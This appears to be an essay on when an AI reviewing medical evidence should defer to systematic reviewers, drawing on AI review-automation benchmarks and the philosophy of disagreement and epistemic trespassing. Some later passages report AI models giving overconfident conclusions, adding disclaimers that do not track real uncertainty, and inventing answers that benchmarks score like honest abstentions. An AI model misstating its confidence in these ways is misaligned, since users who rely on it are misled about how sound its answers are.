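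An AI that remembers a trial the reviewers missed should search for others rather than assume that trial is a random sample of what they missed. It can rerun the reviewers' search with a later end date, apply their inclusion criteria before looking at any results, and pool every trial that meets them. If it can't do that, it should give the trials it remembers less weight than their standard errors alone would justify.

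### Twelve Cochrane reviews in two days

The most encouraging evidence on whether an AI can carry out such a search well comes from a system called otto-SR. Cao (2025) introduced it in *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* as a way to automate a review from search to analysis. otto-SR's *Automating Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* describes the workflow. A user uploads the records returned by a search, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash converts the papers to text, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 selects the ones to include, and OpenAI's o3-mini-high extracts the data.

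The revised abstract of *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* reports a study in four phases:

- **Screening.** The system sorted 32,357 records from five reviews. It kept 96.7% of the eligible studies, and graduate-level researchers using the traditional two-person method kept 81.7%. Both correctly rejected about 98% of the rest.
- **Data extraction.** On 4,495 data points from 495 studies, the system was right 93.1% of the time and the humans 79.7%.
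- **Risk of bias.** The system rated 345 studies from 12 reviews. Its agreement with the reference ratings was 0.98 for randomised trials, on a scale where 1 is perfect, but only 0.74 for studies of diagnostic tests.
- **Updating.** The system redid the main analyses of the 12 reviews in one issue of Cochrane's library, which meant sorting 146,276 records. It found 114 eligible studies, and the original authors had found 64. Two results became statistically significant and one stopped being so.

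The screening phase treated the original reviewers' own decisions as the correct answers, so it couldn't show the system outperforming them. The system did reproduce those expert decisions better than graduate-level researchers did.

In the updating phase, the system found 50 more studies than the reviewers had, about four per review on average. The first version of the abstract gives a median of two per review that the authors had probably missed, so a few reviews must account for many of the 50. Some may also be trials published after the original searches, since the system was updating the reviews as well as repeating them. Conclusions changed in three of the 12 reviews, so in most of them the extra studies did not change whether the result was statistically significant.

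Two human reviewers also examined every discrepancy, and the three changed results come from analyses that humans had verified. The study is strong evidence that an AI can bring reviewers eligible trials they missed, but weaker evidence that an AI should revise a review's conclusion based on trials that only it has checked.

### Finding every study

Sung, Altahsh and Garrison (2026) report less encouraging results in *AI-Assisted Systematic Review* (*JMIR Formative Research*). They repeated the searches of 25 recent Cochrane reviews and had GPT-5 Thinking rank all 144,120 abstracts by how likely the reviewers were to have included them. They decided beforehand to call a tool highly useful if it placed every included study in the top 500 or the top 15%.

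GPT-5 ranked 79% of the main trial reports in the top 15% of its list, but it placed one so low that a reader working down the list would have had to read 89% of the abstracts to reach it. ASReviewLab, a specialised tool that learns from each decision its user makes, did somewhat better on the ten reviews where Sung and colleagues tried it, but it had still not found 11% of the included studies after 500 abstracts. The researchers concluded that humans still need to read every abstract.

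This conflicts with the otto-SR results less than it seems to. Sung and colleagues tested whether a tool finds every study, and a system that keeps 96.7% of them would usually fail that test on a large review. GPT-5 also had only abstracts, while otto-SR used full papers as well.

Later tests have had mixed results. *MetaSyn* (Xie, Su and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.1 the protocols of 86 published meta-analyses, with 200 candidate articles for each meta-analysis. The candidates included about 92% of the original reviewers' studies that the test could score, but the models' reports listed only 48% to 51% of those studies. When GPT-5.4 was given only the right studies, it still listed only 48%.

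That suggests a model writing a whole report at once stops after mentioning about a dozen studies. But a version that judged each title and abstract separately also rejected about half of the eligible studies it had retrieved. Reading full papers may have helped otto-SR, though Pietrancosta, Wang and colleagues found in *The Systematic Assessment of GPT 5 versus Expert reviewers (SAGE) study* that GPT-5 Pro matched humans at screening abstracts but did worse at screening full papers.

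In the cardiology comparison, all five search tools missed the same 26 of the 59 studies in four human reviews, though they returned only about ten articles per query. None of these tests used the strongest models of late 2026, which may well miss fewer studies.

An AI that adds to a review doesn't have to find every trial, because it starts with the reviewers' list. If the reviewers found 80% of the eligible trials and the AI independently finds 80%, together they have 96%. An AI that replaced the reviewers' list with its own would have only 80%. The failures that Sung and colleagues found are therefore a strong argument against replacing a review but a much weaker one against supplementing it, as long as the AI doesn't mostly add trials with favourable results.

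A randomised study described in slides from the National Academies may provide a direct comparison. It would assign the tasks in 10 to 15 Cochrane review updates to conventional, partly automated or fully automated methods.

The AI can make its additions easy to check by recording what it searched, what it rejected and why, so that the original reviewers could judge the new trials themselves. *ReviewPilot* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) points out that ordinary deep-research tools keep no record of the studies they exclude. *Updating a review* (Cumpston and Flemyng) advises Cochrane authors to consider whether new data would have a meaningful effect on the findings. Two sound trials that change the estimate from 5% fewer people with attacks to 12% fewer would probably have such an effect.

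## When the AI thinks the reviewers reasoned badly

Suppose the AI knows of no trials beyond the reviewers' eight but thinks the reviewers drew the wrong conclusion from them. For example, the reviewers counted every patient who dropped out as not having improved, and the AI thinks this hid a real benefit.

Unlike a new trial, an argument about trials the AI and the reviewers have both read gives the AI no new information about patients. The AI learns only that the argument seems good to it, and the value of that depends on how often bad arguments seem good to it.

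Suppose 50 of 1,000 reviews contain a serious mistake in reasoning. The AI raises an objection it finds convincing to 30 of those 50, but also to 190 of the 950 sound reviews. Only 30 of its 220 objections, or about 14%, are correct.

These figures are higher-order evidence, and so is the reviewers' disagreement with the AI.

### Equals who disagree about a restaurant bill

Philosophers have mostly studied this problem for people who are equally reliable. The standard case comes from *Epistemology of Disagreement* (Christensen 2007). Five friends split a restaurant bill equally, and two of them work out the shares in their heads. One gets $43 and the other $45. Neither is tired or drunk. They have often done this before, and when they disagreed, they were right equally often.

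Christensen and Elga hold the equal-weight view, on which the first friend should now think $43 and $45 about equally likely. Before doing the sum, both friends would have said that if they disagreed, each was equally likely to be wrong. Each now finds their own calculation convincing, but they knew in advance that they would. Elga adds that someone who gave their own answer a 70% chance in every disagreement would expect to have been right in 70 of the first 100, and would conclude that they were better at arithmetic than their friend without checking a single answer.

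Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, objects that the equal-weight view makes the original evidence irrelevant. Suppose the evidence supports a credence of 0.3 in some claim, but two peers misread it and arrive at 0.7 and 0.9. If they split the difference, both end up at 0.8, which the view seems to count as reasonable.

A defender can reply that splitting the difference is the right response to a disagreement but doesn't excuse earlier mistakes. Kelly considers a similar reply and finds it odd that two people with the same evidence and the same credence could differ in how reasonable they are. But this is common. Two jurors can hear the same evidence and both vote to convict, one because of the fingerprints and the other because the defendant looks shifty.

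The view also undermines confidence in itself. Weatherson (2013) points out in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise* that not everyone believes it, so its supporters must become less confident in it. *More hope for conciliationism*, a later defence of giving ground to equals, acknowledges that the idea has had a mostly negative reception.

### Judging the other side independently

Suppose the second friend had said $450, which is more than the whole bill. The first friend should clearly stick with $43, but Christensen doesn't think "it's $43, so she's wrong" is a good enough reason. He thinks you must set aside the disputed reasoning when you judge who probably made the mistake. The first friend can do this, because comparing a share with the total is far more reliable than mental arithmetic, and the second friend evidently hasn't made that comparison.

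Being very confident isn't enough. In another of Christensen's cases, a lottery has a million tickets, and you have to add three numbers on a ticket to see whether it won. You add the numbers on your friend's ticket and find that it lost, as you expected. She adds them and says it won. If each of you gets one sum in a hundred wrong, and wrong totals are random, the chance that she won rises from one in a million to about 50%, because a mistaken sum would hardly ever produce the winning number.

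Kelly thinks the independence requirement protects people who don't deserve it. If you set aside your view that certain documents prove the Holocaust happened, you can't count a denier's ignorance of them against him. Grundmann replies that you can tell a document is relevant before you decide what all the evidence shows.

Grundmann's own counterexample is more convincing. Harvey works out that 13 × 13 is 169, and Simon says 159. Harvey's only evidence about Simon's ability is that he once overheard people calling Simon good at arithmetic. Harvey should conclude that Simon is wrong, even though that conclusion relies on the disputed calculation. Grundmann thinks the requirement applies in full only when you have strong independent evidence that the other person is your equal.

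Christensen (2011), in *Disagreement, question-begging and epistemic self-criticism*, argues that the requirement, properly understood, avoids many of the bad consequences critics expect. Combined with Grundmann's limit, it has sensible implications for how the AI should treat reviews. If the AI knows only the reviewers' job titles, an apparent blunder can lower its opinion of them. But if later trials have confirmed dozens of their verdicts, the AI should first suspect that it has misread the review.

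### Does the original evidence still count?

Kelly himself thinks the original evidence and both sides' opinions of it all carry some weight. He imagines a mathematician who finds a sound proof of a famous conjecture. She shows it to one colleague after another, and each independently says it is flawed. She should become less confident, because she knows that people sometimes mistake bad proofs for good ones. One rejection shouldn't lower her confidence much, since a sound proof is about the strongest evidence there is. But if enough colleagues reject it, their opinions outweigh the proof.

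The number of colleagues matters more when they reached their opinions independently. Kelly cites the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who noticed that philosophers of his generation who trained at Oxford mostly accepted a certain distinction, while those who trained at Harvard mostly rejected it. Similarly, ten reviewers who all learned to assess trials from the same handbook count for less than ten who learned separately.

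Dorst argues in *Evidence* that anyone who takes disagreement seriously must also be unsure what their own evidence supports. If you were certain that your evidence supported a credence of 0.7, and a peer with the same evidence was less confident, you would conclude that she had misread it, so her opinion would give you no reason to change yours. An AI that is certain what the eight trials show will likewise learn nothing from the reviewers' disagreement with it.

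Grundmann objects that Kelly's view gives the wrong answer about the bill. The figures on the bill prove that a share is $43. If that proof still counts, the first friend should stay more than 50% confident in $43, but Grundmann thinks she should suspend judgement. He compares her to Judith, who does a calculation perfectly and then learns that she has taken a drug that probably impaired her reasoning. Judith should doubt her answer even though her calculation proves it.

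He therefore extends preemption to equals. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The two answers conflict, both sides have the same evidence, and it supports only one answer.
2. So at least one side has misread the evidence, and it is as likely to be you as the other person.
3. Both of you may be wrong, so the chance that you have misread it is above 50%. (If both are wrong in 10% of such disagreements, the chance is 55%.)
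4. Once you know this, the evidence no longer justifies your answer.

You still know that two competent people reached different answers, which is why the friends should give $43 and $45 equal credence. This also explains why a friend who is 95% confident of $43 should become more confident when she learns that the other is 91% confident of it. Their agreement makes a slip less likely. Simple averaging would wrongly lower her confidence to 93%.

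Grundmann's view seems to require Kelly's mathematician to treat a sound proof as worthless once a single equally competent mathematician rejects it. A defender of the view can reply that she may get new evidence that she hasn't made a mistake, for example by proving the result in a different way. She would then have to set her proof aside only temporarily, at least where a second proof exists.

The first step is also open to dispute, since evidence may sometimes allow more than one reasonable answer. Christensen imagines two doctors who favour different diagnoses because one cares more about simplicity and the other about fit with the data. The first doctor's diagnosis calls for an excruciating treatment. Christensen argues that this doctor would be wrong to order it while admitting that the evidence supports the colleague's diagnosis equally well. He later told the philosophy site 3:16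 that he had come to see whether evidence can allow several reasonable answers as largely separate from whether people should move toward the views of equals who disagree with them.

### When the reviewers are better judges

These views can be adapted to unequal parties. Elga's general rule is to set aside your reasoning about the question and estimate how likely you are to be right, given that the two of you disagree in these circumstances. In the earlier example of 100 questions, the AI and the reviewers disagreed on 41, and the AI was right on 13 of those, so when it learns of a disagreement, its credence in its own answer should be 13/41, or about 0.32. Grundmann's argument gives the same figure because it excludes the AI's reading of the evidence and uses only the track record.

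Kelly would let the figure depend on how good the AI's objection really is. That may be the right account of what the evidence supports, but it is hard for the AI to apply, because a bad objection that it finds convincing looks the same to it as a good one.

Because Elga's rule includes the words "in these circumstances", the AI's credence in its own answer should depend on the kind of disagreement. Suppose ten of the 41 disagreements were about arithmetic, and the AI was right in nine of them. Its credence should then be 0.9 in the next dispute about arithmetic and about 0.13 in other disputes, where it was right in 4 of 31. If it used its overall rate of 0.32 for both, it would defer too much on arithmetic and too little on everything else.

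### Objections the AI can check

The AI can sort its objections by what would settle them.

| Objection to the review | What would settle it |
|---|---|
| An arithmetic slip or a retracted trial | Redoing the sum or finding the retraction notice |
| A statistical error | Rerunning the analysis |
| A disputed judgement about bias or relevance | Other skilled judges or, sometimes, a later trial |
| A rival theory of how the treatment works | New experiments, often years away |

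In the earlier example of a slip, reviewers entered a trial's standard error where its standard deviation belonged. If a group has 100 patients and the standard deviation is 4 attacks, the standard error is 4/√100, or 0.4. Using 0.4 as the standard deviation gives the trial 100 times too much weight. Anyone can see the mismatch by comparing the review with the trial report.

Finding a statistical error takes more skill. Suppose one trial compared two doses of the supplement with a single placebo group of 100 people, and the reviewers entered that group twice, so their average counts it as 200 people. The AI can rerun the analysis with the group split between the two comparisons and publish its code so that others can reproduce the result. People may still disagree about the best correction.

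The AI can't settle by calculation whether patients recognised the supplement by its aftertaste and reported fewer attacks because they expected to improve. The reviewers have probably considered this already, and they are better at judging it than the AI is.

Theories about how a treatment works are even harder to check. The AI might argue that the supplement must work because it helps nerve cells produce energy. Sensible theories of this kind often turn out to be wrong. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart-attack patients drugs to suppress extra heartbeats, because patients who had more extra heartbeats were more likely to die. A large trial then found that two of the drugs increased deaths.

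The AI should defer less on an easily checked objection only if it has done the check. Reviewers can also check their own arithmetic, so serious slips should be rarer than serious misjudgements. Suppose ten reviews in 1,000 contain a serious slip. The AI suspects a slip in six of those ten, but also in 198 of the other 990. Only 3% of its suspicions are right, compared with 14% in the earlier example. If redoing the sums removes all but one of the false alarms, six of the remaining seven suspicions are right, or 86%.

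The check has to be independent of the ability in doubt. Christensen imagines two people with equally good records of just "seeing" whether an eight-digit number is prime. When they disagree, they can settle the question by dividing the number by smaller ones, but not by looking again. An AI that rereads its own argument five times is mostly relying on the same ability that is in doubt.

Even if the AI confirms that a figure in the review differs from the trial report, it may not be an error, because the trial team may have sent the reviewers a correction. The AI should look for a note about this, or ask. It should also check reviews whose verdicts it likes as carefully as the others. If it corrects only the errors that hid a benefit, its overall picture will be too favourable even if every recalculation is right.

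Once the AI has confirmed an error, Hall's analyst rule suggests asking what the reviewers would conclude if they saw it. They would almost certainly accept a corrected sum, but they might well reject the AI's opinion about the aftertaste. The AI can therefore overrule their arithmetic while keeping their ratings of bias.

### A proof that almost nobody understood

In mathematics, a computer can sometimes check the whole argument. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released a large set of proofs by its models, including one of the Unique Games Conjecture. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) explains the conjecture, which is roughly that satisfying many constraints at once can be extremely hard, even if you will settle for a poor approximation. The release included a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check that every step follows from the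 ones before it.

The next day, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs yet. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked on the conjecture for years. She found the paper impossible to read without AI help and said it felt like the work of someone on psychedelics.

Moshkovitz's reaction would be a reason for doubt if there were no Lean version. Because there is one, nobody has to decide whether she or OpenAI's model is the better mathematician. If Kelly's mathematician had verified her proof in Lean, she could have stayed confident even after every colleague rejected it.

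We still have to trust that the checking program works properly and that the statement in Lean means the same thing as the original conjecture. But checking a statement is much easier than checking a long proof.

The rest of the release had no such check, and some of it contained errors. According to *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of some of the results, OpenAI warned that some of those without a Lean version "could have issues". *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 虎嗅网, reports that a day after releasing 722 manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three and corrected 14 because of sign errors.

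Lean could do much less for the migraine review. It could confirm that the reviewers' figures produce their average, but not that patients reported their attacks accurately, that nobody tampered with the assignment to groups, or that the people in the trials resemble the user. Someone has to judge these things from incomplete reports. The verdict also doesn't follow from the trials as a theorem follows from axioms, since a ninth trial could overturn it.

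In social research, deciding what a study measured is often a problem too. The AI-run meta-analysis of persuasion described earlier included a study of which messages people preferred, not which ones persuaded them, a mismatch that checking the arithmetic would not have revealed.

An AI can still calculate whether a disputed judgement matters. For its complaint about dropouts, suppose one trial had 100 people in each group. In the supplement group, 40 improved and 20 dropped out. In the placebo group, 35 improved and 10 dropped out. If no dropout improved, as the reviewers assumed, the supplement group did better by 5 percentage points. Depending on how many dropouts actually improved, the supplement group could have done anywhere from 5 points worse to 25 points better.

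The AI can run the same test on all eight trials. If the pooled result shows no clear effect at either extreme, the AI can accept the verdict without deciding who is right about the dropouts. If the result changes, the verdict depends on who is right, and the AI should give its own view only as much weight as its record in similar disputes supports.

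## Judging outside one's field of expertise

An AI's record at assessing trials is weak evidence of how well it judges other questions, such as why patients stop taking their pills. Human experts face the same problem when they change fields. Linus Pauling won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and for peace, then claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and the common cold. When researchers tested the idea and found no such effects, Pauling accused the medical establishment of fraud and careless science.

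*Epistemic Trespassing* (Ballantyne, 2018) defines trespassers as people who are competent in one field but pass judgement in another where they lack competence. Ballantyne treats a field as a set of questions, possibly a very narrow one. An expert has enough of the relevant evidence to answer those questions reliably and enough skill to interpret that evidence well. Outsiders may lack the evidence, the skill or both. They can still investigate the field's questions, but holding confident opinions about the answers is a problem.

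### Questions that belong to several fields

Ballantyne thinks that most trespassing is harder to spot than Pauling's, because many questions are "hybridized", meaning that a good answer needs evidence or skills from more than one field. Explaining what killed the dinosaurs, for example, requires palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography, and hardly anyone is an expert in all four.

Another such question is whether COVID lockdowns did more good than harm, which Levy (2024) uses in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* to show how hard these questions get. Epidemiologists can estimate the infections prevented, but lockdowns also slowed the economy, and experts don't agree on how a slowdown affects health. One study linked the 2008 recession to more than 250,000 extra cancer deaths in richer countries, while other research finds that overall mortality tends to fall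 in recessions.

Not knowing everything relevant isn't always a fault. Ballantyne imagines a mechanic with a reliable five-minute test for an engine problem. She needn't worry about what a second test that takes hours would show. But a trespasser, someone who judges a question outside her field, knows that the question needs another field's resources, so she has reason to doubt that her own are enough. Ballantyne concludes that the trespasser should be less confident unless she has a good defence.

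### What a trespasser can say in defence

She might say that the other field has nothing relevant to offer. Ballantyne accepts this defence from people who ignore astrologers. But it is much easier to call a field worthless than to tell whether it is, and he says he has lost count of the philosophers who have told him that a famous problem in his own specialty was a waste of time.

If she says instead that her own field's evidence settles the matter, she needs to explain why informed people are still arguing about it.

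Ballantyne expects experts who judge outside their field to defend themselves most often by saying that their skills carry over, and he answers with psychology experiments. In one, schoolboys shot at an underwater target. Boys who had learned how water bends light adjusted faster when the experimenters changed the depth. Their skill transferred, but the new task was almost the same as the old one. In Brazil, children who did sums correctly while selling peanuts in the street couldn't solve similar problems on paper at school. Skills can also transfer when they shouldn't. When researchers told pupils that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked how old the captain was, about three-quarters gave a number.

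These experiments show that nobody should assume a skill has transferred, but they don't show that it hasn't. Ballantyne argues more convincingly that experts who judge outside their field usually have no track record in the new one. If a classical pianist claims to play jazz like Oscar Peterson, we ask to hear it. An AI can demonstrate its skill more easily than Pauling could, since researchers can test it on hundreds of questions from a field. Even if its skills transfer, it still needs the field's evidence.

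### Taking a field's word for it

Pauling could have reported cancer researchers' findings on vitamin C without trespassing. Satta (2022), in *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony*, assumes that accepting someone's testimony doesn't count as judging the matter yourself, and Levy likewise applies the term only to people who rely on their own assessment. An AI that reports a review's conclusion about a migraine supplement is therefore not trespassing, however little it understands about migraine, but it risks trespassing when it replaces the reviewers' reading of the trials with its own.

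Lackey would object to an expert flatly asserting something they know only from other people, as in the case of the oncologist who had never seen the scans. Bird and Hills (2024) reply in *Expert Assertion and Knowledge* that such assertions are inevitable and frequent because scientists divide up their work so finely. An AI can mostly avoid the dispute by naming the people it is relying on.

Testimony helps less when experts conflict. Philosophers have suggested that laypeople compare experts' track records, biases, and how well they answer each other's arguments. Levy thinks doing this properly takes expertise that laypeople lack. For instance, it takes inside knowledge of a field to tell whether its members agree because each has checked the evidence or because they copy one another. He concludes that people mostly extend the trust they already have, from a university to its researchers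 or from a journal to its papers. An AI that picks between two conflicting reviews because one is better argued is making its own judgement, even if it describes that as deferring.

### Holding a view and announcing it

Under Ballantyne's principle, people should lower their confidence once they recognise that they are judging matters outside their expertise. But Pauling apparently never recognised that he was doing this, and he did more harm by persuading patients than by being wrong in private.

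DiPaolo (2021), in *What's wrong with epistemic trespassing?*, wants an account that also covers trespassers who don't admit what they are doing. He argues that trespassing is wrong because trespassers abuse an expert's authority and neglect how vulnerable novices are to it. On this account, a chemist who privately overrates vitamin C may be making a mistake, but he hasn't yet done what makes trespassing objectionable. This is broadly compatible with Ballantyne's account, which concerns what to believe rather than what an expert owes an audience.

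The philosopher Mikkel Gerken defines trespassing by testimony as testimony by an expert in a domain other than their own (*Trespassing Testimony in Scientific Collaboration*, 2023). He had earlier proposed a guideline, quoted by Satta, that the speaker should say such a statement isn't expert testimony if the audience is likely to take it as such, or could reasonably do so. In one of his examples, a local news station interviews a meteorologist about global warming. When the interviewer asks about marine life, she can answer, but she should add that this isn't her area.

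Satta thinks this may be enough on television but not in court. In 1988 Curtis Weeks, a Texas prisoner with HIV, spat in a guard's face. Saliva doesn't transmit HIV, but a jury convicted him of attempted murder after hearing from four "experts on HIV". One was a psychologist with no medical training and another was an orthopaedic surgeon who had read up on AIDS. Both testified that the guard could have caught the virus. The appeals court upheld the conviction because the jury had chosen to believe the witnesses who said saliva could transmit HIV.

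Satta argues that a disclaimer wouldn't have fixed this. After hours of testimony, jurors remember more easily that a witness was an expert than which statements the witness qualified. Judges are also supposed to admit only qualified experts, so when a judge lets the witness keep speaking, that is evidence of expertise too. He concludes that expert witnesses shouldn't make such claims at all.

A general chatbot is closer to the meteorologist, and a disclaimer such as "I may be wrong about this" can do some good. A system that a hospital provides to advise its patients is closer to the witness, because patients will reasonably assume that the hospital checked which topics the system is fit to discuss. Its operator should restrict what it answers and not rely on disclaimers.

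### Neighbours and squatters

Fields overlap, so an expert in one field can be qualified to judge a claim in another if that claim falls within the overlap. A pharmacist can warn a neurologist that two of a patient's migraine drugs interact badly, because pharmacists study drug interactions for years. A statistician who knows no cardiology can notice that a heart trial counted its placebo group twice, but has no special insight into whether six weeks is long enough for the drug to work.

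The economics blogger Noah Smith objects more harshly in his Noahpinion post *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* Fields mostly decide for themselves who counts as an expert, and he thinks a group can end up "squatting" on a subject by praising its own members' work. He thinks one school of macroeconomists did this for decades and then gave bad advice during the 2008 financial crisis. He also credits the journalist Zeynep Tufekci, an outsider to epidemiology, with being right about masks early in the COVID pandemic when the health authorities were wrong.

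Smith adds that outsiders bring new ideas. In a study he quotes, researchers asked roofers, carpenters and inline skaters how to get people to wear uncomfortable safety gear, and each group came up with more novel solutions for the other groups than for its own. But novel ideas can be false, so someone still has to test them. Smith lists outsiders who succeeded and Ballantyne lists outsiders who embarrassed themselves, but neither counts how often outsiders are right.

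Levy grants that outsiders are sometimes more reliable than a field's own experts, but he wants clear signs that the field has gone wrong, such as a bad record across the whole field. This is a sensible test for an AI. If later trials keep overturning a field's verdicts, the AI has reason to trust them less, whatever it thinks of the field's theories.

### Can an AI trespass?

Taken literally, Ballantyne's definition of trespassing doesn't fit an AI that learned from the writings of every field at once, because it has no home field to leave. Levy points out that the definition also excludes novices, but argues that they do something just as unreliable when they settle expert disputes for themselves. Ballantyne and Dunning (2018), in *Trespassing Onto Other Experts' Turf*, use the word for untrained novices too. Whichever definition we use, we still have to ask whether the AI has the evidence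 and the skill to judge.

An AI often has plenty of evidence, so the case in Ballantyne's paper that fits it best is someone who has another field's evidence but lacks the skill to interpret it. Papers report what researchers found, but less of what they learn on the job. Someone who has run headache trials, for example, may know that some patients fill in a month of diary entries in the waiting room, and may recognise the suspiciously neat data that result. An AI could pick up some of this from textbooks and published criticism, but nobody can tell how much without testing it.

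DiPaolo's concern about borrowed authority also applies to AI, though in a changed form. An AI has no discipline whose prestige it can borrow, as Pauling borrowed that of chemistry, but a user who has watched it fix a spreadsheet may trust it about a drug dose. It also writes equally smoothly about both. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, use the term "Epistemia" for the substitution of plausible language for the evaluation of evidence. Users are badly placed to notice this substitution. *Pseudoexpertise* cites Plato's remark that only a real doctor can unmask a fake one.

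Gerken's guideline would help if the AI's disclaimers showed where its competence ends, but there is reason to doubt they do. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) found that phrases that perform hesitancy without reflecting real uncertainty were about twice as dense in texts by language models as in texts by either human experts or non-experts. Suppose an AI adds a disclaimer to 90% of its answers in fields where it is weak and 80% in fields where it is strong. A disclaimer then has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1 in favour of weakness, so a user who ignores it loses very little. Common tests don't discourage this either, since a model that invents answers can score the same as one that honestly declines (*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, 2026).

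### Do masks work?

Suppose a commuter asks an AI whether wearing a mask on the train will prevent infections. A review that relies on one large trial found no clear effect. The trial covered 900 villages of 100 people each, and health workers urged people in half of the villages to wear masks. In those villages, 9.2% of people caught an infection, compared with 9.8% in the others.

The first thing to check is statistical. Neighbours infect each other, so 100 people from one village tell you less than 100 people from different places. The usual correction divides the number of people by

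1 + (village size − 1) × ρ

where ρ measures how alike people in the same village are. If ρ is 0.02, the divisor is about 3, and the 90,000 people count as roughly 30,000. Without the correction, the 95% interval for the benefit runs from 0.2 to 1.0 percentage points, which looks like a clear effect. With it, the interval runs from −0.1 to 1.3. The reviewers were right to call the effect unclear, and someone who knew only about infections might have missed the reason.

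The AI's broad knowledge also helps it notice that the trial tested *urging* people to wear masks, while the commuter asked about *wearing* one. Suppose 40% of people in the urged villages said they wore masks, compared with 10% elsewhere. If the extra 30% account for the whole 0.6-point difference in risk, wearing a mask lowers a person's risk by 0.6/0.3, or 2 points, from 10% to 8%. The trial would then show a reduction of only 6%, even though wearing a mask reduces risk by 20%.

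Broad knowledge can also mislead the AI here. Statisticians use that division in drug trials where some patients skip their pills, and it assumes that one patient's pill doesn't affect anyone else. A mask may also protect the people near its wearer. If so, part of the 0.6 points comes from protecting others, the figure of 2 points overstates how much a mask protects its wearer, and the AI has applied a familiar method where it doesn't belong.

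A behavioural researcher would also ask whether observers counted the masks or people reported their own use, since people tend to say they follow health advice when they don't. If observers had found only 20% wearing masks in the urged villages and 5% elsewhere, the same division would give 4 points, a 40% reduction. The reviewers have no special authority on this point either if none of them studies behaviour.

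Ballantyne suspects that we have to trespass into other fields to answer most important questions, and suggests working with experts from those fields, who can test our answers. For an AI, that means looking for what infection specialists and behavioural researchers have written about this kind of trial, or asking them. A second copy of the same model playing an epidemiologist would be a poor substitute because it would have the same gaps.

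Ballantyne also allows experts to make conditional claims about other fields. The AI can say that if masks protect only their wearers and people reported their mask use honestly, the trial's best estimate is a 20% reduction. It shouldn't give the commuter the 20% figure without those conditions. It can say that urging whole villages to wear masks had no clear effect on infections, but that most people there didn't wear them, so the trial can't show how well a mask protects someone who wears one.

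## How well AI systems weigh evidence, and who is right when they disagree with reviewers

How much an AI should trust its own reading of the migraine trials depends on how well it reads trials. One way to test its ability is to give it the studies behind a published review and see whether it reaches the reviewers' conclusion.

Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, compared the answers of 24 models from 2024 and early 2025 with reviewers' conclusions on 284 questions from 100 Cochrane reviews. In their test, MedEvidence, they gave each model the relevant studies, some only as abstracts. The model had to choose whether an outcome was higher, lower or the same under one treatment compared with another, whether the effect was uncertain, or whether there wasn't enough data. DeepSeek V3 did best, matching the reviewers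 on 62.4% of the questions, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 matched them on 60.4%.

The models rarely answered "uncertain", even when the reviewers had. One question asked whether testing pupils daily at school after they had been near someone with COVID led to more infections than sending them home for ten days. The only trial gave a ratio of 0.96 for infections with symptoms (95% interval 0.75 to 1.22). The reviewers called the effect uncertain because the interval was wide and many staff had missing test results. DeepSeek answered "no difference" and mentioned neither problem. It also relied on the figure for infections with symptoms, though the question was about all infections.

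Another question was whether the drug methylphenidate reduces fatigue. DeepSeek concluded that it did because fatigue fell significantly in Parkinson's patients who took the drug but not in those on placebo. The reviewers had found no difference. DeepSeek's inference is a common mistake. Suppose fatigue falls by 6 points on the drug and 3 on placebo, each with a standard error of 2.5. Only the first fall is statistically significant, but the difference between them is 3 points with a standard error of about 3.5, which could easily be due to chance.

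DeepSeek matched the reviewers 92% of the time when every study, read alone, pointed to their answer, and 41% when none did. Polzak and colleagues conclude that models, unlike experts, aren't sceptical enough of weak findings. That is probably right, but DeepSeek also judged what each study showed on its own, so part of the gap may come from DeepSeek misreading the same study twice. Telling the models to grade the quality of each study didn't fix the problem, and DeepSeek's performance dropped by nearly 20%.

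### Results from 2026

Later tests mostly require the AI to find the studies as well, so their scores aren't comparable with 62%. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) hides the review and has an agent search for evidence and write a conclusion. The agent's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, is high only if most of its statements match the review and it covers most of the review's conclusions. The best model at the test's launch scored 0.34. In a September 2026 update covering 185 recent Cochrane reviews, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.41 and six other new models scored between 0.30 and 0.32. An agent can lose points by missing studies, weighing them badly or leaving out something the reviewers concluded, so the score doesn't measure only how well it weighs evidence.

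*EvidenceAgentBench* (Gumus, 2026) tested four open-weight models on a laptop, using 65 questions from Cochrane reviews published between July and October 2026. Another model graded the answers on the direction and size of the effect, the certainty of the evidence and the harms. The agents' average scores were between 0.84 and 0.90 when they could find the review, and between 0.32 and 0.57 when Gumus hid it. They were much better at reporting a review's conclusions than at reconstructing them without it, which is a good reason for an AI to look for a review first. But some of the gap was inevitable, because the answers were graded against those same reviews.

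The agents were still overconfident when the review was available. Depending on the agent, 19% to 33% of answers used wording that didn't fit the certainty of the evidence, and 78% of those were too strong. For example, an answer might say that a drug "reduces" attacks when the evidence supports only "may reduce". In an earlier test, *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering* (2025), GPT-5 rated evidence quality correctly only 38.8% of the time.

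### Judging research proposals

Reviewers make some judgements that no calculation can settle, such as whether a trial's design could answer its question. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested a related skill by asking models which of two proposals for AI safety research is better.

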